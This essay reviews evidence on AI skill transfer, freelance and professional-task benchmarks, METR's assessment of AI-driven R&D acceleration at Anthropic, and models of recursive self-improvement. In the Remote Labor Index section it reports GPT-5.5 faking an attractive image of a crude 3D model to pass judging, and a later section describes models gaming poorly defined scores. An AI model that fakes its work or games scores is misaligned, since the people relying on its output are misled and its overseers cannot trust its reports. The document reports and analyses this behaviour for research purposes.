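Other experiments give conflicting results about which skills transfer between fields. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed levels of accuracy for models trained in one of four fields and tested in another. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the original model. Maths was the most useful field to train on and the hardest to improve by training on something else. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in any of four fields improved maths, but training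 in other subjects hardly changed performance on logic problems and puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on maths preserved a model's other skills but improved them only a little. The strategy a model learns may explain some of these differences. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used invented problems about functions on strings of text, and found that intervening on the model's strategies made its skills transfer much better.

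The models that Huan's and Yin's teams trained were small, and large labs train on far more varied tasks. Patel says the labs are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings will produce a general ability to solve problems. He considers it an open question whether this will work, but Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when people use it with longer ones, and Patel takes this as a discouraging hint. He asks how skill would carry over from office tasks to building a business if it does not carry over well from short tasks to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

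Progress at the frontier is uneven too. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 49 of 50 research problems in physics, did slightly worse than its predecessor on tasks from 44 occupations, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored about 45 points lower on the Elo scale, which rates competitors by their results against each other. With a gap of that size, Astra should win about 44% of direct comparisons with the older model. But Astra took only 24 turns per task, against 45 for its predecessor, so the lower score may reflect less work per task rather than less ability.

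### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole projects that clients would pay for. The 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers who had already completed them, cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video and product design. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the original brief and files, and three people decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

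Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The index therefore relies on people's overall judgement, which is slow to use as a training reward. A judge spent about 11 minutes on each piece of work, so a thousand practice attempts with three judges each would take about 550 hours.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents often delivered incomplete or corrupted files, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

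Better working conditions account for some of the increase. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to explain if models are improving only at maths and code. The rise doesn't show that skill in maths and code spread to design, because developers may also have trained models directly on similar projects. Reed reports that Mechanize, which builds training tasks, describes each one as a week of an engineer's work on one weakness observed in a leading model. Training on such tasks would produce real progress, but developers would have to pay for separate work on each weakness.

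The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted this judge to match people's verdicts on older models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are bad at operating such software for the same reasons AI workers are. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but using it as a training reward might have taught a model to fake more pictures.

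A high score on the index would still fall short of superintelligence, because the standard is one freelancer's acceptable work, not the work of the best experts. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, cooperating with a team or waiting to see whether something succeeds.

### A request that omits the problem

Professionals often have to notice a problem that nobody mentioned. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 tasks in healthcare and finance. The healthcare tasks would take a professional about 14 hours on average, and the finance tasks about 17. Each task comes with a short request and a folder of files, many of them irrelevant. In one, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. The files show that someone entered a share price as rand when the source gave it in South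 African cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million.

An AI judge checks the agent's work against a list of about 50 criteria, and the agent passes only if the work meets all of them. Of the 30 model configurations tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. Agents often accepted a false premise in the request, or carried a wrong number through an otherwise consistent analysis.

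This scoring is severe, since an agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria would pass only 22% of the time. A good professional might also miss one. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, Opus 5.5 would have passed 62.4% of attempts in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. But because the criteria count equally, an agent could then pass despite missing the most important one. Finley and colleagues describe how an agent could find the error in the share price but release the reports too early, and still meet 95% of the criteria.

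Making professional work checkable can also change the work. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks from many industries that a program could grade. Their example of an unsuitable task is "Design an RPG game with monsters", which has no objective target. Reproducing an existing game is suitable because a program can compare the copy with the original. When they introduced the test, agents fully completed less than 1% of its hardest tasks on average. Snorkel AI reports that by November 2026 the best model passed 45.9% of a set of 122 public tasks. That score is impressive, but copying a game does not require deciding what would make a new one worth playing.

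### Better engineering, similar models

Lambert expects rapid progress in engineering because developers can measure so much of what they want to improve, such as how many tokens a chip processes per second during training or how much each answer costs. He expects AI agents to optimise the whole process within a few years. He thinks they could automate research on pretraining in two to three years, at least for choosing designs and data for today's kind of model. The resulting models would be much cheaper and easier to experiment with, but not very different in nature.

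He suspects that researchers who expect AI to surpass them are extrapolating from its rapid gains in engineering. He expects models to make many connections between neighbouring fields of biology and chemistry, but does not know whether this will begin a new era of discovery, with cures for most cancers, or merely speed up existing research. His forecast would still hold if AI made a great deal of progress, with large economic effects, but did not become superhuman outside maths and code.

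One of Lambert's observations could count in favour of faster transfer. Labs buy many of their training tasks from outside companies, and he says much of what they buy is poor, yet they still see a return on it. He thinks the quality is clearly fixable. Experiments with today's tasks may therefore underestimate how much a model could learn from better ones.

### Practice that a data centre cannot supply

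Reed argues more broadly that even fully automated AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In Reed's view, AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at tests of political or business skill, but nobody would know whether it had got better at politics or business.

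The argument starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise. For programming, the internet holds the work itself, but for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning no public archive of the steps founders take to raise money from investors. A more efficient learner would not help if the relevant data did not exist.

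Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because the AI would have to judge success at tasks it did not yet understand, and because some of the information does not exist until people act. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that customers reveal what they want by buying things, and a simulator cannot know their choices in advance. He gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game. He spends weeks planning for it and finds his plans useless about five minutes after the other players start to move. He concludes that superintelligence will require slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy.

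Reed's first step is too strong, even though experience with real customers and voters is clearly valuable. Four months after he published the essay, GPT-6 Astra did well at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although it may have practised on similar ones. Some people also do very well with little practice, such as first-time founders and politicians who may fight only a dozen elections in a lifetime. So there is evidently enough data for a learner as efficient as a person. Reed anticipates this reply, and asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which learning algorithm is best without testing the candidates on a varied set of real problems.

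### Three kinds of missing data

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers might lack quantity (more data of a kind they already have), quality (better examples of the same skills) or coverage (examples of skills that are missing from the data altogether). The essay considers how each shortage would affect three successive periods.

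In the first period, AI learns to do AI research as well as people. Forethought accepts that data shortages might delay this significantly, because skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer to other tasks only to a limited extent, so developers might have to collect examples of many separate parts of the research process.

In the second period, automated researchers rapidly improve AI software. Forethought does not expect a shortage of data to matter here, because better software needs less data to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse data across experiments. Data quality is a greater difficulty. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human skill, for instance by paying former bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for a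 long time about each one.

Gaps in the training data also become a problem, because people have written millions of explanations of today's methods but none of the methods that AI has yet to invent. AI might therefore match human researchers on current methods but fall behind them on methods it invents itself. Forethought calls the resources needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

Forethought argues that these obstacles would slow progress, but that it would still accelerate. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. This depends on the proportional delay staying the same. If the first improvement took 1.5 times as long as expected, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought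 thinks the proportional delay would be roughly equal at every stage, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of this period. A roughly constant delay seems reasonable for new methods, since each one starts without a human literature. It is less obvious for quality, because examples may become harder to check as they get further beyond human ability.

Forethought addresses Reed's question when it discusses the third period, in which AI learns the rest of the economy's jobs. It agrees that trained networks transfer badly, but argues that learning algorithms transfer well. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. Evolution shaped the human brain for a life of hunting, and people now use it for string theory. Developers could design a learning algorithm using maths and code, then test whether it also learns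 video games, accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. They would still have access to the outside world, so they could include some real jobs too.

This reply largely gives up the direct half of premise 5. Forethought does not expect skill at maths to carry over to law or medicine. It relies instead on automated researchers to invent a more efficient way of learning. If they succeed, collecting the data might not take long. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year after the second period.

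Companies might refuse to share such recordings because their private knowledge protects them from competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI developer could pay them more than they would lose, or train a separate model for each company's exclusive use, though that model would learn more slowly without other companies' data. It admits that distrust, employees' resistance and the law could still block these deals. Recordings also would not shorten clinical trials. An AI might learn from them to run trials as well as the best human teams, which is all that superintelligence requires here, but it would still have to wait for the patients' results.

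## Whether automated AI research leads to superintelligence

Forethought's reply to Reed relies on AI taking over AI research. If that happens, today's models do not need to be good at law or video editing, because automated researchers could build a successor that learns both. For this indirect half of premise 5 to hold, AI has to be good at AI research, the research has to speed up by more than enough to offset its growing difficulty, and the resulting systems have to be good at tasks other than AI research.

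### From mathematics to AI research

Patel bases his November 2026 forecast on models' progress in mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Millennium Prize solution followed in 2026. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths, namely great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

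Patel considers AI research easier than mathematics in one respect, because it depends less on new concepts. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use the method without knowing why it works. He says deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. Testing thousands of unremarkable ideas would therefore be much more productive in AI research than in mathematics.

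The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have put together the transformer, the network design that nearly all LLMs now use, two years before Google researchers published it in 2017. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on any earlier part of a text. Attention could carry information across long passages and let more of the training run in parallel. As in the fish-oil case, important parts were already in print. But his argument relies on hindsight, because researchers in 2015 could have tried many other combinations that would have led nowhere. Still, a lab can test many such ideas on small models, so automated researchers with enough chips could make progress even if most of their ideas failed.

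AI research also has targets that a machine can measure. In pretraining, the main one is the loss on held-out text, meaning text that developers kept out of the training corpus:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of 3 bits per token, and one that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 2 bits. A researcher can therefore tell after a single run whether a change to the network's design helped.

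Engineering has similar targets. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test of how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026.

The labs now rely heavily on AI for their own research. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But these figures measure use, and a lab could spend seven times as much on agents without getting seven times as much research.

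### Who chooses the measure

Cindy Wu objects that most of the work of building general AI is defining scores that models cannot game. If a score is poorly defined, models find ways to raise it without getting better at what it was supposed to measure, and developers have to make costly repairs later. Defining a score well requires data and training tasks, and Wu says Patel avoids this difficulty by assuming AI will also automate data production.

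Patel replies that good general measures already exist, such as held-out loss. Others would be how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, or how soon a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that a method can prove more general than the score that led to it. Researchers developed the transformer to improve machine translation, but it was just as good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. Developers first debugged reasoning models on school maths and simple programs, and people now use them for many other things.

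His measures have different weaknesses. Held-out loss is hard to cheat on as long as the text stays out of training, but it measures only text prediction, and much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Performance on unfamiliar games seems closer to general intelligence, but labs can train models for it. GPT-6 Astra already needs fewer actions than the median person in the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but by Patel's own account it still can't work as his video editor, which is roughly what Wu would predict.

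The point about methods is more persuasive. If a narrow test can lead researchers to a broadly useful algorithm, labs don't need a perfect measure of general intelligence. They can try each promising method on a range of imperfect tests and keep the methods that help on most. But Patel's examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and many techniques that raised translation scores didn't help with other tasks.

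On data, Patel cites his study with Jerry Han, in which the main improvements came from better filtering and machine-written text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI that matched them could presumably do it too. But the study covered only pretraining. Wu's objection is much stronger for reinforcement learning, where Patel estimates that each skill requires hundreds of outside experts.

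### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work but paid METR nothing. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

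METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff involved. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates:

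| How METR compared the periods | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, and the higher figure could still be right. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, and adding the newest one raised the estimate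 from about 1.7 to 1.9. The scores are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score on many benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. If progress rose to 1.9 times its old pace and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

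Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even those who saw the removed evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

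METR has some reasons to be lenient with Anthropic and some to be strict. One team member declined a job offer from the company, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. But its findings were less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version of the document, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

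The doubling also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR measured only well-specified tasks, and it considers the link to broader ability uncertain.

### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling is a much bigger change than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She notes that better algorithms are only one source of progress, since labs also train on more chips each year. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress still doubles, the whole increase has to come from algorithms.

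Write g_C for the old rate of progress from extra compute and g_A for the old rate from better algorithms. If the total doubles and g_C stays the same, algorithmic progress has to rise by a factor of

$$\frac{2(g_C + g_A) - g_C}{g_A} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms, the factor is 2.5. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3 and then widens it to 2 to 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

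Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). Without more compute, speeding up discovery two to three times would take four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more labour every month. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that about ten times as much effective labour would be needed, but considers a much higher or lower figure plausible.

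She compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because people get in each other's way and some work has to happen in sequence.

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI sooner, the acceleration might compound. Cotra writes that the naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation (not Cotra's own model) shows how that could happen. At double the old pace, Anthropic makes a year's worth of old progress in six months. Suppose each such step makes research s times faster, but also makes the next step d times harder. Each step then takes d/s times as long as the one before. With s fixed at 2, the results depend entirely on d:

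| How much harder each step gets | First step | Second | Third | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harder | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | All further steps fit within a year |
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | All further steps fit within two years |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Progress stays at double the old pace |
| 2.5 times | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9.4 months | Progress slows down |

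Chips and electricity would run out before any real process could fit unlimited progress into a year, but even a few steps of the first kind would be dramatic. METR's estimate is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it compares the average pace in two periods, and a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant would produce a similar result. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for Cotra's extrapolation, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

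### Waiting for experiments

The usual reason to expect a bottleneck is that AI can't speed up every part of research equally. Suppose a project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend five of them thinking, writing code and analysing results, and the other five waiting for experiments to finish. AI that does the first half seven times faster cuts it from 35 days to 5, but the experiments still take 35. The project now takes 40 days instead of 70, so it is only 1.75 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

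$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 7 times faster | AI does it 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.75 times | 1.98 times |
| 80% | 3.2 times | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 5.4 times | 16.8 times |

If AI can speed up only half the work, the whole can become at most twice as fast. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) quotes Patel as saying that AI already works at about ten times human speed and that automated researchers would work around the clock. Together, these would give 42 standard 40-hour weeks of work per week, but only for the parts that do not involve waiting.

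Cotra's square-root rule is more optimistic. It implies that seven times as much effective labour makes discovery about 2.6 times faster, and it puts no ceiling on the speed-up because it assumes that more thought can always make up for a shortage of compute. This is partly true. Researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments, learn more from small models and stop a failing run sooner, but they cannot make a three-month training run finish in two weeks. The actual speed-up is probably between the two calculations, and it may move towards the first as AI takes over more of the thinking and experiments become a larger share of the remaining work.

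*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the economist's version of this concern to give a different explanation of METR's result. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses to train its main models, but it did not publicly rule out faster growth in the compute for experiments. Karthik Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute were at twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive would be "crazy" not to give them more chips.

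Tadepalli therefore expects experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's labour does. METR may have accounted for this in the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but readers cannot tell. AI would still be partly responsible for the compute's contribution if it was the reason for buying more chips. But the acceleration would be less self-reinforcing, because each further step would require more hardware, and a lab can copy software faster than it can obtain chips.

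### How much faster researchers say they are

Cotra notes that an estimated tenfold speedup fits what Anthropic's staff report. METR described informal Slack polls in which employees chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. By October the reported speedup had reached 12 times. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and Tadepalli thinks figures of this size are implausible.

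Tadepalli had earlier accepted them. In his first analysis of the METR assessment, he calculated that if AI made researchers seven times faster, it could account for an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. He worked out that this would also imply Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers, or losing 91% of its experimental compute, to giving up its best models. The 98% follows if research speed grows only with the square root of headcount, since a fiftieth of the staff would work at about a seventh of the speed. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree to either exchange.

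When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the square-root rule, losing 40% of the staff slows research by a factor of only 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that a gain of that size would speed up overall progress by 10–12%, and he expects the true effect to be larger, but not by much.

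This comparison leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, so it understates the total benefit of AI. That may not matter much here, because METR's baseline period also included some AI use. A more serious limitation is that the answers come from another company, and Anthropic's researchers might rely on their models more.

People are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. Tadepalli wrote his review of the METR assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That fivefold gain on one intense piece of writing is little evidence of how much AI helps with the rest of his job. He also doubts that people who report being 12 times as productive would say they were 1,100% more productive, although the two mean the same thing.

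Past studies support this caution. A METR (2025) progress report discusses a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers believed that AI had made them faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial doesn't show how large today's gains are, but people may still misjudge them. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey put their median gain in speed at 3 times, but the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

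Controlled experiments can instead underestimate how much AI helps. METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, but the new trial left out many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably many of the keenest AI users. METR therefore considers the gain it measured a likely lower bound.

Counting output also doesn't settle how much AI raises researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that researchers' output more than doubled, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In Redwood Research's *If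 Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely for the models of that time. By this he meant a gain as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings.

Under Cotra's assumptions, making researchers two or three times faster would not be enough to explain METR's result. Algorithmic discovery would be about 1.4 to 1.7 times faster, and if algorithms supply half of all progress, the overall pace would rise by only 20–37%. So if the gain is that small, either Anthropic's pace has not doubled or something besides AI labour, such as experimental compute, accounts for much of the increase. Cotra's figure of ten would be large enough to explain the doubling, but it comes largely from assuming that AI caused it. The only direct support for a number that high is the emoji polls.

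### How strong the loop is

Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but he argues that the effect is too weak to sustain itself. From the data available in September, he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep going without ever more money, chips and people.

One can picture this as a chain reaction. Suppose one unit of improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce k further units, each of those produces k more, and so on. The total is

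$$1 + k + k^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as k is below 1. If k has to reach 1 before the process can sustain itself, a loop that is five to ten times too weak has a k of 0.1 to 0.2. Each unit of improvement then grows to between 1.11 and 1.25 units in the end. This is a useful bonus but not an explosion.

Smith summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data indicate that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Returns also diminish, so each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. In a later essay, Naam argues that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people think. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

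Another of Naam's reasons was that he saw no sign of acceleration in September, but METR found one at Anthropic six weeks later. His point about rising costs has more recent support from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose November analysis Smith describes. They agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find or, in terms of the earlier table, that d is probably above 1. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because d could still be smaller than s.

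Google DeepMind's figures also count against a strong loop. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the lab's own progress. Tadepalli notes that the lab's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

He also argues that if AI's help with research were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind instead of catching up. Six months earlier, he and others had thought that it could not compete, because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to pull further ahead. The newest Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks. He concedes that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models. Google also has enormous computing resources, which would help explain the recovery if compute matters as much as he thinks.

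All this evidence is compatible with the loop getting stronger. Naam's estimate is a snapshot from September, and in half a year Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it. If k rises with each generation of models, it may not stay below 1, even if it is 0.2 now.

### From automated researcher to everything else

Tadepalli argues that METR's findings are about the automation of AI research and have no bearing on what happens next, even if the loop becomes strong enough. The AI Futures Project uses them to forecast superintelligence because its model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything as one more research milestone. Many people who expect a longer wait reject that assumption because they think the later step depends on things outside the lab, such as collecting data on jobs unrelated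 to AI. METR's findings are no reason for someone who held this view before November to change it. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to take a side.

Patel defends the later step by arguing that progress in AI research has always had broad effects. GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, including tasks that no one at OpenAI was specifically working on. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separates those two models, and thinks the resulting systems would be general in the way that people are. But the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 came partly from a great deal of new data, much of it collected from paid experts, and faster improvement in algorithms would not automatically speed up data collection.

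The indirect route therefore depends on whether automated researchers can find a learning algorithm that needs much less data. They could seemingly work on this inside a lab, because sample efficiency is easier to measure than political or business skill. A lab can leave a subject out of training, give each candidate algorithm the same small amount of material on it and test what the system has learned. For a textbook subject such as organic chemistry or contract law, the test could be an exam. It is harder to set an exam for running a company or leading a clinical team, so a lab would have to hope that an algorithm that learned textbook subjects quickly would also learn these skills quickly.

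## How fast capabilities have grown, and what the trends measure

Premise 6 is that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. People who predict a date usually start from how fast AI has improved and rely mainly on two measures. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of human work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score.

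### Ability in hours of human work

METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon is not how long a model can work unattended. On tasks they can do, models are usually several times faster than people.

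To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a formula for it that we can rearrange as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 0.5, the curve predicts success on 93% of one-hour tasks, 80% of six-hour tasks and 27% of 160-hour tasks, so the model's 80% horizon is six hours.

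The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
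| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. Only the last row includes the correction.

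METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives almost the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days (a factor of 3.6 per year), but 131 days for models since 2023 (a factor of 7) and 89 days for models since 2024 (a factor of 17). Some of the faster recent growth comes from the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days, so growth was slower but still speeding up.

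The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, since some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction because people differ so much in how fast they work.

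### Models that outgrew the test

By early 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's set. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had estimated about 40 hours for Mythos from its scores on other benchmarks, but the longest task in the set took 30 hours.

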